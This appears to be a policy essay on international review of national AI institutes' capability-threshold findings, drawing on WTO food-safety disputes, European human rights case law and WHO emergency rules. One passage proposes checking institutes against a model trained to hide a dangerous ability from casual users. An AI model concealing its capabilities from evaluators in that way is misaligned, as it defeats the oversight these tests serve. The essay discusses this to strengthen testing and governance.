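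An AI threshold could combine words and numbers in the same way. Suppose that under the nerve-agent agreement, a model crosses the threshold if it can "meaningfully assist" an untrained person, and that raising the success rate in a trial by at least 20 percentage points is always enough to cross it. Country A's institute finds that a model raises the rate from 10% to 25% and reports that it does not cross the threshold. A reviewer who upheld the report only because the increase was less than 20 points would repeat the Korean panel's mistake. The model might still have given meaningful assistance, for instance by getting people through the one step they could not have managed alone. The reviewer has to address that possibility or explain why "meaningfully assist" adds nothing to the 20-point test.

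States could prevent most of this trouble by stating in one sentence of the agreement whether the number defines the phrase or only sets an upper limit.

The reviewer also has to decide how seriously to take a government's own account of what a standard means. The WTO Appellate Body expects panels to give that account weight, particularly if the government set its level of protection in advance, stated it precisely and kept to it. The panel in the Korean case had seen no evidence of how Korea followed the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle before the dispute, and one of its experts called the principle a process with no easily discernible end point. The panel did not discount that part of Korea's standard, though it might have done so on these grounds.

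Similar wording would suit a duty on AI developers to keep reducing a danger, but it would be useless as a capability threshold because no test result could show whether a model had crossed it. An international body should also give little weight to a condition that a government mentions only after seeing the score.

### Should reviewers judge the science at all?

Guzman (2005), in *Food Fears*, argues that WTO panels should stop reviewing the science behind health measures. Panels would defer completely to governments on how much risk to accept, how to read the evidence, and whether a measure fits the risk assessment. They would still check that the government had followed the treaty's procedures and published what it had to, and that the measure didn't discriminate, act as a disguised trade barrier, or restrict trade more than necessary.

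His argument rests largely on what happens after a government loses. Health rules are politically sensitive, the WTO's means of enforcement are weak, and a government may refuse to comply. The European Communities kept their beef ban after the 1998 ruling. From 1999 the WTO allowed the United States to impose trade sanctions of up to $117 million a year in response, and Canada up to $11.3 million, so the ruling led to more trade restrictions instead of fewer.

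One objection is that a protectionist government can follow every procedure. Guzman replies that having to publish and explain a measure would expose the government to pressure at home and abroad, which would limit the abuse. Hoekman and Trachtman are less willing to give up the science test. They point out that a rule can treat domestic and foreign goods identically and still protect local firms, for instance when complying costs foreign firms more. They see the demand for a scientific basis as a way to find out what a rule is for. If nobody can identify a plausible health risk, the rule probably has another purpose.

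A procedural review would miss that country B's whole finding depended on an unsupported estimate by the institute's staff that defenders would stop half the attacks. The institute kept its logs and reported the estimate, so if it also ran the same test on domestic models, it could pass every one of Guzman's checks. And if no company in country B published its model weights, there might be no comparable domestic model to use in checking for discrimination.

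Guzman's argument is more convincing for beef than for a worldwide halt, because a halt would also deprive people outside country B of the model, and they can reasonably expect someone to check the evidence. His warning about defiance still applies. It is a reason to remand a finding rather than overrule it when time allows, because a government may find it easier to let its own institute correct the finding than to accept someone else's.

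Prévost also wants to keep a limited review of the science. She warns that too much deference would let governments get round the science requirements, while too little would make them less willing to comply.

### Thirteen years over beef

The United States began the WTO hormones dispute in January 1996 and settled it with the European Communities in May 2009. Canada settled in 2011. The Europeans kept their ban but agreed to admit more beef from untreated cattle.

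The first panel and appeal took about two years. Most of the remaining time went on Europe's refusal to lift the ban, the 17 new studies, the revised law of 2003, and the second round of litigation, which ended in 2008.

Even a two-year case would be far too slow for AI. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of releasing the model. Delay is tolerable in trade disputes because exporters will still want to sell beef when the case ends, but most AI users will have moved on to newer models within two years.

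### The end of the Appellate Body

The Appellate Body needs three judges to hear an appeal, and it fell below that number on 11 December 2019, according to *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* (Hart and Murrill, 2021). WTO members appoint the judges by consensus, so any one government can block an appointment. The Obama administration blocked a judge's reappointment in 2016, objecting to "abstract discussions" in his opinions. The Trump administration then blocked every appointment as the remaining terms ran out, and the Biden administration continued the policy.

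The US government justified the blockade by accusing the judges of overreach. The USTR's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) describes American concerns going back more than 20 years. According to Hart and Murrill, the United States complained that the judges missed deadlines, finished cases after their terms had ended, re-examined facts and treated their own rulings as binding precedent. It also accused them of inventing obligations, mainly in disputes over subsidies, technical regulations, and trade remedies such as anti-dumping duties.

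The Korean case involved two of these complaints. The appeal took about a year, against a limit of 90 days, and one judge stayed on to finish it after his term expired. But the WTO Appellate Body blamed the delay partly on its own vacancies, which the United States had helped to create.

Close review of food-safety science seems to have played little part in the collapse. The United States had benefited from such review as a complainant against the European Communities, Japan and India. It wanted more deference when other countries challenged its own agencies' decisions. In 2002, Congress told American negotiators to seek rules under which panels would defer to the "fact-finding and technical expertise" of US agencies that investigate foreign trade practices.

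Other governments' views also matched their interests. The WTO Appellate Body records that in the 2008 hormones appeal, Australia, which has strict quarantine rules, argued for "considerable deference" to the European risk assessment. New Zealand, which was challenging those quarantine rules at the time, defended the panel. States negotiating an AI treaty will probably ask for deference to their own institutes and close review of everyone else's.

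Overreach was the main stated reason for the blockade, and some other governments shared parts of the complaint. Former judges and some scholars defended the Appellate Body, partly because the treaties it had to interpret were vague. The consensus rule let one government shut down appeals for everybody over its complaint.

A government that loses before a panel can now appeal "into the void", as Prévost describes. Nobody can hear the appeal, so the panel's ruling never becomes binding. The EU and several other WTO members set up an interim appeals system in 2020, but the United States did not join.

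Food-safety panels have continued to rule, but the losing states have not always accepted their rulings. Costa Rica did not appeal when it lost the avocado case in 2022. In December 2024, a panel ruled largely against Panama's restrictions on food from Costa Rica, and Panama appealed to the empty Appellate Body, which keeps the ruling from taking effect. An AI treaty could avoid this by letting a panel's ruling take effect while an appeal is pending, and by filling vacant seats automatically when states cannot agree on a judge.

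## Reviewing a finding that a model did not cross a threshold: the European human rights test

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that one of the 46 Council of Europe states has broken the European Convention on Human Rights. Some complainants say their government did too little about noise, pollution or climate change. Anyone who distrusts a finding that a model did not cross a threshold has much the same complaint, since the finding lets a developer release a model that may be dangerous.

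The Court rarely works out for itself how dangerous something is. It usually asks how the government investigated the danger and whether it listened to the people at risk. It also leaves the government a margin of appreciation, which is wider in some cases than others.

### What the Court concedes and what it keeps

The Court gave the classic statement of the doctrine in *Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976). Richard Handyside had published *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a reference book for schoolchildren with a section on sex. British police seized copies, and a court convicted him under the obscenity laws. He complained that this violated his freedom of expression, and lost.

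The Court reasoned that European countries had no shared view of morals and that national authorities, because they knew their own societies better, were "in principle in a better position than the international judge" to give an opinion (quoted in Molbæk-Steensig, 2023, *Subsidiarity does not win cases*). It therefore left some discretion both to the legislature that wrote the law and to the courts that applied it.

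But the Court kept the power to make the final decision. The national margin "goes hand in hand with a European supervision", so the Court reviews the national authorities' decisions, including whether their reasons were good enough, without taking their place.

The legal philosopher George Letsas separates two ideas within the doctrine, as Vogiatzis (2019) explains in *The relationship between European consensus, the margin of appreciation and the legitimacy*. The first concerns whether a person has a certain right at all. The second is that an international court should defer to national authorities because they are better placed to decide. Only the second applies to a capability finding, and it is weaker there because a model can do the same things in every country.

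### Night flights at Heathrow

The leading case on states protecting people too little is *Hatton and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2003). Eight people who had lived near Heathrow Airport or under its flight paths complained about a scheme for night flights that the British government introduced in 1993. Instead of limiting the number of flights, as earlier rules had, the scheme gave each type of aircraft a noise rating and limited the sum of the ratings, so airlines could fly a few loud aircraft or a larger number of quieter ones. Several of the applicants said aircraft woke them at four or five in the morning and they couldn't get back to sleep.

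The government relied on a 1992 study of 400 people living near four airports. The study found that aircraft noise rarely woke the average sleeper, although 2 to 3% of people were much more sensitive. The applicants objected that nobody had studied how noise keeps people from falling asleep or going back to sleep, which was a large part of their problem. The government later accepted that this needed more research.

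In 2001 a smaller panel of the Court ruled against the United Kingdom by five votes to two, partly because the government had not carried out a "specific and complete study" beforehand. The Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges that rehears important cases, reversed this by twelve votes to five. It held that decisions on complex environmental and economic policy must involve "appropriate investigations and studies", but don't require comprehensive data on every aspect.

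The British process met that test. The government had restricted night flights since 1962 and set the rules for at most five years at a time, so that each new scheme could take account of new research. It had published its proposal and the results of the sleep study, and sent the proposal to groups representing residents. People could comment, and could go to court if the government ignored their comments. The Grand Chamber also gave weight to the fact that the most sensitive residents could move away without losing money on their homes.

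The two sides disagreed about whether the nights had become noisier under the scheme. The Grand Chamber said it could make no firm finding on this, but still ruled for the government. The five dissenting judges called the ruling a step backwards that put economic considerations ahead of basic health.

The United Kingdom lost on another point, by sixteen votes to one. At the time, British courts could ask whether the scheme was irrational or unlawful, but not whether it was a justified limit on people's right to respect for their homes. The Grand Chamber was willing to defer to the government's balance of interests, but required that someone within the country be able to examine it properly.

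The main *Hatton* test is too easy for a capability finding to pass. An institute could run a respectable trial, publish it, invite comments and still measure the wrong thing, as the sleep study arguably did. An international body also cannot leave the central factual dispute open when a duty depends on the answer. The British scheme was a compromise that the government could adjust after five years, whereas the release of a model's weights is permanent.

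### Swiss climate targets and Norwegian oil

Two more recent cases are stricter. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), four women and an association of older Swiss women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The European Court of Human Rights refused to hear the four women's complaints, because it applies an especially strict test for showing that climate change has harmed a particular person, but it heard the association's. The Court's press release, *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024), reports that it found a violation of the right to respect for private and family life by sixteen votes to one. Switzerland had missed its own target of cutting emissions by 20% between 1990 and 2020, and it had not worked out how much it could still emit in total.

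The Court gave states a narrow margin of appreciation on whether to commit to fighting climate change and on the goals they set, because the threat is grave and they have already agreed on the overall aim. It gave them a wide margin on the means, such as whether to tax fuel or subsidise heat pumps. The Court also found unanimously that Switzerland had denied the association access to a court. The Swiss courts had turned the case away without considering compelling scientific evidence.

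The case against Norway concerned the government's 2016 decision to grant ten exploration licences in the Barents Sea. The Norwegian parliament had opened the south-east Barents Sea to oil exploration in 2013, after an impact assessment made up of 24 studies. Nobody had properly assessed the emissions from burning the oil and gas abroad, which can far exceed those from extracting them. Two environmental groups and six young people complained, and the Court ruled in *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (2025), which became final in January 2026.

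Before a state authorises an activity that could seriously harm people through climate change, the Court requires it to assess the effects on the environment. The assessment must be "adequate, timely and comprehensive", carried out honestly and based on the "best available science". For an oil project, it must quantify the expected emissions, including those from burning the fuel in other countries. The authorities must also check whether the project fits their legal duties on climate, and they must consult an informed public while all the options are still open.

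The European Court of Human Rights acknowledged that Norway's process fell short of this, but found no violation. A company that finds oil needs another approval before it can extract any, and an exploration licence gives it no right to expect one. The Norwegian Supreme Court had said that the authorities must refuse approval if climate considerations require it, and the government had promised to assess the omitted emissions at that stage. The European Court accepted this promise, which seems generous given that it knew the ministry had apparently approved several earlier projects without such an assessment, and warned that widespread exemptions would defeat the purpose.

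These requirements suit a finding that a model did not cross a threshold better than the *Hatton* test does. "Best available science" would cover elicitation, so an institute that tested a new model with outdated methods would not meet the standard. Quantifying the danger would mean publishing a success rate with its uncertainty. And if an assessment of an oil project has to count emissions abroad, an assessment of a model should count the people abroad whom its misuse could harm.

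The requirement that an assessment be timely matters most. Norway could postpone part of its assessment because extraction needed a second approval after exploration. An AI treaty could similarly let a developer finish training a model but require the full test before release. But if the developer publishes the weights before the test, there is no later approval at which to correct a mistake, so even a sincere promise to test afterwards would be worth very little.

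### What makes the margin wider or narrower

The Court has no fixed formula for how wide the margin should be. It often considers four factors, and each suggests a question about the institute that found that a model did not cross a threshold.

| Consideration | Usual effect in Strasbourg | Question about the institute |
|---|---|---|
| The right at stake | Narrower for intimate matters | Did it search hard enough, given the harm a mistake could do? |
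| European consensus | Wider where states disagree | Did it follow accepted test practice, or explain why not? |
| National security and technical judgement | Wider | Did it have better access to the model than anyone else, and can an outsider check what it keeps secret? |
| Quality of the national process | Wider if the authorities studied the question and heard the people affected | Is it independent of the developer and the ministry, does it publish its methods, and does anyone outside review them? |

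How much the European Court of Human Rights defers to a government depends partly on the right at stake. The Court gave the British government more room over night flights than over criminal laws against homosexuality, which intruded on a much more intimate part of private life. Under the climate cases, grave and irreversible harm also calls for a better assessment. A nerve agent can kill many people, so an institute that finds a model can't help make one should have to show that it searched thoroughly for that capability.

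**Consensus.** The Court's research division compares the laws of the member states to see whether they agree. In *Evans v. the United Kingdom*, a case about frozen embryos, the Court said the margin is wider where states disagree about how important an interest is or how best to protect it. Vogiatzis finds that consensus often, but not always, determines how wide the margin is. In an Austrian case about donated sperm and eggs, the Court saw a growing consensus but still left a wide margin because the law in that field was changing quickly.

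Methods for testing AI change even faster. The institutes' network has published advice on automated question-and-answer tests but hasn't yet agreed on how to run trials with human volunteers. An institute that ignores the published advice without explanation should lose deference. Where there is no agreed practice, the Strasbourg rule would widen the margin, but for capability tests the lack of agreement should narrow it. Disagreement about morals may be a reason to let each country decide, but disagreement about how to find a dangerous ability makes each result less certain and gives the body more reason to look closely.

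In 2002 militants took hundreds of hostages in a Moscow theatre, and Russian forces pumped gas into the building before storming it. Spielmann (2012) notes in *Allowing the Right Margin* that the Court was prepared to grant Russia a margin of appreciation on the "military and technical aspects". It still ruled against Russia, because the authorities had planned the rescue badly and had not investigated it properly afterwards.

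An institute may similarly have good reason to keep a chemical-weapons test secret. That wouldn't justify hiding how many approaches the institute tried or how long it had the model. It could show the rest to a few outside specialists with security clearance.

The institute's access must also actually be better. In a Norwegian case about press photographs of convicted people, Judge Christos Rozakis wrote that the Court should apply the margin only where national authorities "were really better placed" to assess local conditions. An institute that had access to a model for a few days, with its safeguards on, knows little more than an outsider with an ordinary account could find out.

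**The national process.** The United Kingdom lost a 2005 case about its ban on prisoners voting partly because the Court saw no evidence that Parliament had ever weighed the interests involved. Vogiatzis urges caution, since one might question whether an international court should assess debates in a national parliament. This worry is weaker for a technical institute, because asking who can edit its reports or whether the developer pays for its tests doesn't interfere with a country's democracy.

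Independence from the developer was also an issue in the Norwegian case, where the oil company prepares the impact assessment at the last stage. The environmental law group ClientEarth told the Court that assessments paid for by a project's backers often favour the project. The Court thought that the legal duty to use relevant, up-to-date and sufficient information was an important safeguard against bad faith. For AI, that duty would require someone who can tell when the information is insufficient, because a developer usually knows much more than the institute about how to get the best performance from its own model.

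### A clean report on a national champion

Suppose that under the nerve-agent agreement, a model crosses the threshold if it raises the success rate of untrained people by at least 20 percentage points. Country A's leading AI company has a new model. The national institute belongs to the industry ministry, which also owns a fifth of the company.

The institute gets the model for two weeks with its safeguards on. It gives 20 volunteers the model and another 20 a search engine, and asks both groups to attempt the harmless stand-in task. Three people succeed with the model and two without it. The institute reports that the model did not cross the threshold, in a four-page summary that the ministry read before publication. It withholds the instructions it gave the volunteers, citing national security. No other institute has had access to the model.

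The possible harm is grave, and the release would be permanent if the company published the weights. The institute had access that nobody else had, but only to a version that refuses dangerous requests. If the threshold concerns what the model can do, the trial may have tested its refusals rather than its knowledge of chemistry. Secrecy could justify withholding the task, but it doesn't explain why the summary leaves out how many kinds of instructions the testers tried. The ministry would profit from the release and could have changed the text. None of this proves the finding wrong, but there is little reason to give it more weight than its evidence warrants.

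That evidence is weak. The difference between the groups is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −17 to +27. The trial therefore does not rule out a rise of more than 20 points, which would cross the threshold. With 60 people in each group and the same success rates, the upper end of the interval would be about +17, below the threshold.

Suppose instead that the institute were independent, had the model for two months with the safeguards off, published its methods and let a foreign institute watch. The body could reasonably trust that the trial measured the right thing, without repeating it. But with 20 people in each group, the interval would be just as wide. A good process is a reason to trust the institute on questions a reviewer can't easily check, such as whether the testers tried hard, but it can't make up for too few volunteers, which the reviewer can see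 from the report.

The body should therefore send back the first finding and ask for a larger trial of the unrestricted model, with an outside observer. Under *Hatton*, the body might well have accepted the report, since the institute carried out a study and the Court doesn't require complete data.

### When the threshold is shared but the tests are national

It would be a mistake to apply the two-part margin from the Swiss case to AI by giving states no freedom over the threshold, which they set together, and wide freedom over the tests, which each institute runs in its own way. Tests of a model aren't "means" in the sense that the Court had in mind.

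Switzerland can choose its own climate policies because countries count their emissions under common rules, which lets others check the result. A capability test is comparable to those counting rules, because it is how the result is measured. An institute that can design its own test without limits therefore has a good deal of control over the result.

In the trade example, a model crosses the cyber threshold if it can break into a defended network in at least one in 20 attempts, or 5%. Suppose two institutes test the same model. One uses the developer's standard software and succeeds in one of 50 runs, or 2%. The other spends two months improving the setup and succeeds in six of 50, or 12%. A body that left both institutes a wide margin would have to uphold one finding that the model did not cross the threshold and another that it did, so the shared threshold would mean different things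 in the two countries.

An AI body could follow the Norwegian judgment, in which the Court set a minimum for the assessment but left states a wide choice of climate policy. The body could require each institute to show that its test would have detected a model over the threshold. The institute could run the same procedure on a model that developers had trained to have the ability but hide it from casual users. If the testers missed the ability in that model, their report would be weak evidence that the new model lacked it.

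Beyond that minimum, the margin could be wide for choices that depend on local budgets and priorities. An institute could hire whom it liked, write its own software and choose the order of its tests. The government could also decide what to do about a model just below the threshold, such as requiring the developer to watch for misuse.

If a common minimum specified only what a test must be able to detect, institutes would be free to find better ways of meeting it, and states could raise the standard as elicitation improved. Some evaluators may object that a common minimum would keep methods from improving in a young field, and it probably would if it prescribed particular prompts or software.

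### Outsiders, science and the use of studies

The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti made one of the best-known attacks on the doctrine in 1999. He argued that a margin based on moral relativism conflicts with the idea that human rights are universal. He was particularly concerned about minorities, because a court that defers to the national political process is deferring to a majority that can outvote them and may have harmed them. Foreigners are even worse off because they have no vote in that country.

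The Court has only partly addressed this problem. In the Norwegian case, it treated the worldwide effects of emissions as a reason to give climate protection considerable weight, but the duty it described is owed to people within the state's jurisdiction. On the day of the Swiss judgment, it turned away six young people from Portugal who had complained about the emissions of 32 other countries. An AI body that copied the Court's rules on who may complain would shut out most of the people at risk from a wrongly cleared model.

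Defenders of deference could reply that foreigners have their own governments to speak for them in an international body. That is a fair reply if any member state can see the evidence behind a finding and challenge it. If only the home state can see the evidence, other governments will have little basis for challenging the finding.

Another criticism is that the Court relies heavily on facts established by national authorities and courts, even when the question is scientific. That makes sense for a question such as how many people live under a flight path, but less sense for whether a chemical damages the lungs, since the answer is the same everywhere and the government may have an economic reason to play the danger down. Judge Tim Eicke, who dissented in the Swiss case, noted that detailed engagement with scientific evidence isn't part of how the Court currently works. The Court has the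 power to consult independent experts, but it has mostly used its investigative powers to hear witnesses and visit sites.

In the Swiss case the Court relied partly on the missed emissions target, without explaining in detail why Switzerland's measures were inadequate. A missed target is some evidence of poor effort, but careful people sometimes miss targets too. Relying on outcomes is a more serious problem for AI, because the bad outcome might be an attack, so a reviewer has to be able to criticise a weak test before anything goes wrong.

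The Court has some good reasons to defer to national findings of fact. National courts have usually examined the evidence already, its own judges are lawyers, and neutral experts are hard to find in a heated dispute. It would also be overwhelmed if it established the facts afresh in every case. An AI body would hear far fewer cases, nearly all of them technical, so it could employ people who understand the tests.

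More studies don't always settle a case. In *Dubská and Krejzová v. the Czech Republic*, two women challenged rules that stopped midwives from attending home births. Most of the research before the Court found no added risk from home births under certain conditions, such as a low-risk pregnancy and a qualified midwife. The Grand Chamber still ruled for the government in 2016 and gave it a wide margin of appreciation. *(Not) Proving the Public Good*, an article about the case, argues that the Court appears to examine the substance of such evidence, but that more studies may add controversy without deciding the outcome.

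The ruling is easier to defend as a judgement about priorities. The Czech government could accept the average figures and still want a hospital close by for the rare emergency, or prefer to spend its money on maternity wards. But if the Court decided the case on that basis, it should have said so. An international body could avoid the same confusion by ruling separately on what the model can do and what a government may do about it.

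### Whether the margin helps governments win

Many governments believe they would win more often if the Court used the margin more. Molbæk-Steensig tested this on 21,954 judgments from 1960 to 2019, of which 1,868 mention the margin. A judgment can contain several rulings, for example on different rights. The Court found a violation in 56% of the rulings in judgments that mention the margin, and in 80% of the rulings in judgments that don't.

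She finds no clear relationship between the phrase and a win for the state. In her simplest model, whether a judgment mentions the margin explains only about 4% of the variation in results. She thinks the phrase mainly marks hard cases, where the law is new or contested. The Court filters out many weak complaints before judgment, and many of the remaining easy cases are clear violations. Hard cases are more evenly balanced, so states win a larger share of them whether or not anyone mentions a margin.

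Her figures are more consistent with the governments' belief than this conclusion is. In judgments that mention the margin, the share of rulings in the state's favour is higher by 12 percentage points when she controls for how important the Court's staff rated each case, 17 points when she controls for separate opinions by individual judges, and 21 points when she controls for whether the Grand Chamber heard the case. All three differences are statistically significant. They are compatible with the low 4% figure, which means that other factors matter far more in any one case.

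But the gap doesn't show that the phrase causes wins, because judges may decide to defer first and then write about the margin to explain why. Molbæk-Steensig read 202 of the more important cases from 2012 to 2019 and found that the margin had no effect on the Court's reasoning in about 17% of them. Sometimes only a dissenting judge or one of the parties had brought it up.

About two-thirds of the mentions in those 202 cases didn't specify whether the margin was wide or narrow. An institute told only that it had "a margin of appreciation" wouldn't know how good its evidence had to be.

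Governments nevertheless agreed at a conference in Brighton in 2012 to add the phrase "margin of appreciation" to the Convention's preamble. David Cameron, then British Prime Minister, wanted the Court to take more account of national decisions and hoped this would also reduce its workload. Sir Nicolas Bratza, then the Court's President, replied that the Court was not convinced that writing the margin into the Convention "would serve any useful purpose", because the margin needs to be flexible. The states adopted the change in 2013 as Protocol 15, which took effect only in August 2021, after the last of them had ratified it.

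Protocol 15 affirms that national authorities have the main responsibility for securing rights and a margin of appreciation in doing so, subject to the Court's supervision. The Court had said roughly the same in *Handyside*. The protocol doesn't specify how wide the margin is or what should change its width. Molbæk-Steensig also finds that the Court used the phrase "margin of appreciation" most often, relative to its output, in the 1980s and 1990s, long before the campaign to promote it.

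In August 2024 the Swiss government criticised the Court for applying the Convention to climate policy in this way and said Switzerland already met the judgment's requirements, according to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland*. The government still took part in the Council of Europe's process for checking whether states comply.

In 2025 the pressure came mainly over migration. In May, the leaders of nine countries, headed by Italy and Denmark, published an open letter asking for more freedom to expel foreign nationals who commit crimes. In December, four years after Protocol 15 took effect, 27 of the 46 member states signed a joint statement that also sought more latitude on migration. Some of them had expected the protocol to give them that latitude.

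## Deciding when evidence is incomplete and time is short

An institute that tests a model honestly will sometimes be unable to say whether the model has crossed a threshold. Suppose country C's institute tests a new model against the agreed cyber threshold of one successful break-in in 20 attempts. The model fails in all 30 of the institute's tests. The 95% upper bound on its success rate is still 9.5%, well above 5%, so the institute reports that it cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold.

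This doubt is cheap to settle. Another 29 attempts would cost about $2,500 at AISI's figure of about $85 a run, and if they also failed, the upper bound would fall just below 5%. Other doubts take longer to settle, because the developer supplied only a version of the model that refuses dangerous requests, or because nobody has yet worked out a good test.

Developers already act on inconclusive findings. In May 2025 Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's own threshold for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, but it released the model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule that out.

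An international body shouldn't automatically count such a report as a finding that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold. An institute could otherwise use bad testing to stop a foreign model, if the report counted as a finding of crossing, or to clear a domestic one, if it counted as a finding of no crossing. Trade law has a separate rule for this situation.

### The four conditions of Article 5.7

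Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement lets a government restrict imports provisionally when "relevant scientific evidence is insufficient". Mercurio and Shao (2010), in *A Precautionary Approach to Decision Making*, set out the four conditions that WTO panels apply:

1. The scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases its measure on the pertinent information available, including what international organizations and other governments know.
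3. It seeks the further information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

A government has to meet all four conditions. Japan failed the last two in the dispute over its fruit tests. It had not looked for evidence on whether each variety needed separate testing, and its measure was about 50 years old, which made it hard for the panel to call it provisional.

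Insufficient evidence is different from uncertainty. In the Japanese apples case, the Appellate Body held that evidence is insufficient when it doesn't allow an adequate risk assessment. Japan argued unsuccessfully that this should also cover questions that existing research had failed to resolve to its satisfaction. By the same standard, an international AI body would have to weigh conflicting evidence if two institutes ran sound tests and got different answers. If the only institute stopped after 30 runs, the body would have too little evidence, and a provisional halt might be justified while someone gathers more.

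Mercurio and Shao find the second condition unclear on whether "pertinent information" could include scientific opinions that have not been peer reviewed. Excluding those would rule out most reports on frontier models, so an AI treaty should state that logs and transcripts count as pertinent information.

### When new results unsettle an old finding

The panel in the biotech crops dispute read Article 5.7 very narrowly. Six European countries had banned or restricted genetically modified crops that the European Communities (EC) had approved, and the EC defended these measures as provisional. One was Austria's April 2000 ban on T25 maize. A European scientific committee had assessed the maize before its approval, and it confirmed its assessment in November 2000 after considering Austria's information. The panel reasoned that since the committee had carried out a risk assessment, the evidence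 must have been sufficient for one, and Article 5.7 therefore didn't apply.

The bans then failed under the ordinary rules. Austria defended its ban on another type of maize by citing laboratory studies of harm to monarch caterpillars and other insects. The panel found that none of these studies evaluated how likely such harm was in the field, so none was a risk assessment.

Howse and Horn, in *European Communities*, object to the panel's approach because it would let a government rely on Article 5.7 only if nobody had attempted an assessment, and scientists usually discover the limits of their evidence by attempting one. The same rule would be dangerous for AI. An institute reports that it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a capability threshold only after attempting an assessment, so that report could not justify a provisional halt. A January report that found no crossing would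 also prevent a provisional halt in April, regardless of what testers had learned since.

The WTO Appellate Body took a different view in 2008, in the second hormones dispute. Besides its permanent ban on one hormone, the EC had provisionally banned five others. The panel had ruled that earlier evidence could become insufficient only if a "critical mass" of new evidence called its fundamental precepts into question. The Appellate Body found this too inflexible. It held that new evidence from a qualified and respected source is enough if it does more than add to existing knowledge and casts doubt on whether the older evidence still permits a "sufficiently objective assessment of risk". The Appellate Body reversed the panel without deciding whether the provisional ban was lawful.

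Mercurio and Shao prefer this test, and question why a government with a critical mass of new evidence would need a provisional measure. The test also fits the way evidence about models accumulates. Suppose an institute clears a model after 100 failed attempts, and three months later another team succeeds once in ten attempts with a new tool. That success shows that the first setup may have missed something, so the 100 failures no longer support a finding of no crossing, even though one success in ten doesn't show that the true rate is at least 5%. Fifty more failures with the old setup would only supplement what the institute knew.

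A rival government could try to get a finding reopened by raising false doubts about it, so the body should insist on seeing the transcript of any claimed new success before it reopens the finding.

### Rules for a provisional halt

The four conditions convert fairly directly into rules. The periods below are illustrative and don't come from any treaty.

| Condition in Article 5.7 | Rule for a provisional halt |
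|---|---|
| Insufficient evidence | The institute states what it could not establish and which test would settle it |
| Available information | The body bases the halt on logs, transcripts or reports that it has seen |
| Duty to seek more | The first institute and one from another country finish that test within 30 days, and the developer gives both full access |
| Review in reasonable time | The body decides by day 45, and can extend the halt once, to day 90 |

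A second institute guards against a flaw in the first one's setup, or a reluctance on its part to find anything. Under the first rule, the developer also knows what would end the halt. Anthropic's customers had no such information during the American shutdown of June 2026.

A harder problem arises if nobody does the test. The four WTO conditions are cumulative, so a government that adopts a justified provisional measure and then neglects the research loses its right to the measure. Mercurio and Shao describe Lang's (2008) concern that the government would then have to produce a full risk assessment, even though provisional measures are meant for cases where there isn't enough evidence for one. Lang would treat research and review as separate duties, so a government that neglected them would be in breach but could keep its measure.

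For AI, whether a halt continues when testing stalls should depend on who failed to act. If the halt always ended, country C's government could get its own developer's model released by keeping its institute idle. If the halt always continued, a rival government could keep a competitor off the market the same way. The halt should therefore continue for as long as the developer withholds access. If an institute misses its deadline, the body should give the testing to another institute, with day 90 as the final limit.

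If the developer has cooperated fully but no institute has done the test by day 90, the halt should probably lapse, even though nobody understands the danger any better. States that find this alarming would have a good reason to pay for the test. If the institutes have tested and the answer is still unclear, the body has to decide on the evidence it has, using the cut-off probability that the states chose.

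### A fast procedure from public health

The International Health Regulations, a treaty on the international spread of disease that binds nearly every country, show that an international organization can be required to work quickly. Amendments that took effect for most of those countries in September 2025 kept the treaty's short deadlines and added a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency. The United States rejected the amendments.

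Each country must be able to assess reports of urgent health events within 48 hours. If an event may be an international emergency, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of its assessment. WHO can also ask a country to verify reports from other sources, and the country must give a first reply within 24 hours.

If WHO's Director-General thinks an emergency exists, he consults the country concerned. If they can't agree within 48 hours, he seeks the views of a committee of experts and then decides. The country can present its case to the committee and nominate one of the experts on it, but it can't veto the decision. The Director-General's recommendations expire after three months unless he extends them.

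These deadlines would barely have been short enough for Kimi K3, because AISI and CAISI published their assessment only four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. Under the Regulations, notification, verification and consultation can take up to four days, which could have left the committee no time before the release. An AI body would need to run these stages in parallel, or hear from the institutes while they were still testing.

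A dispute with Tanzania in 2019 shows how much WHO still depends on the country it is reviewing. On 10 September WHO learned from unofficial sources that a patient with suspected Ebola had died in Dar es Salaam. Tanzania reported on 14 September that it had no Ebola, but it didn't share the clinical details or send samples for an outside laboratory to check. On 21 September WHO announced that it had too little information to assess the risk.

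Tanzania had in effect found that no threshold had been crossed, and it withheld the evidence. WHO could make its doubts public, which had some value, but it could not collect a sample. An AI body would face the same obstacle with a model that only the home institute can test. Its rules should therefore allow a provisional halt when a government or developer refuses access, which WHO's rules do not.

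The Regulations also set no deadline for the Director-General's decision. WHO announced Guinea's Ebola outbreak in March 2014, and the Director-General declared an emergency 138 days later, on 8 August. Internal emails that the Associated Press published in 2015 showed that officials worried in June 2014 that a declaration might anger the affected countries. An AI treaty would need a deadline for the international body as well as for the institutes.

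States may accept such a fast procedure partly because the Director-General's recommendations are advice that governments can ignore. Letting one official order a compulsory worldwide halt after a few days of consultation would give that official much more power. States might be more willing to agree to this if the first halt could last only 30 days and a larger group had to approve any extension.

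### How far AI moves during a review

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) during a review lasting m months.

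| Period | Length | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO's consultation with a country | 48 hours | 0.02 | 1% |
| Longest provisional halt in the rules above | 90 days | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| Ebola in West Africa, WHO's announcement to declaration | 138 days | 1.3 | 2.4 times |
| Cartagena Protocol, general period for import decisions | 270 days | 2.5 | 5.5 times |
| One-year review | 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times |
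| Biotech crops panel | 31 months | 8.6 | 380 times |
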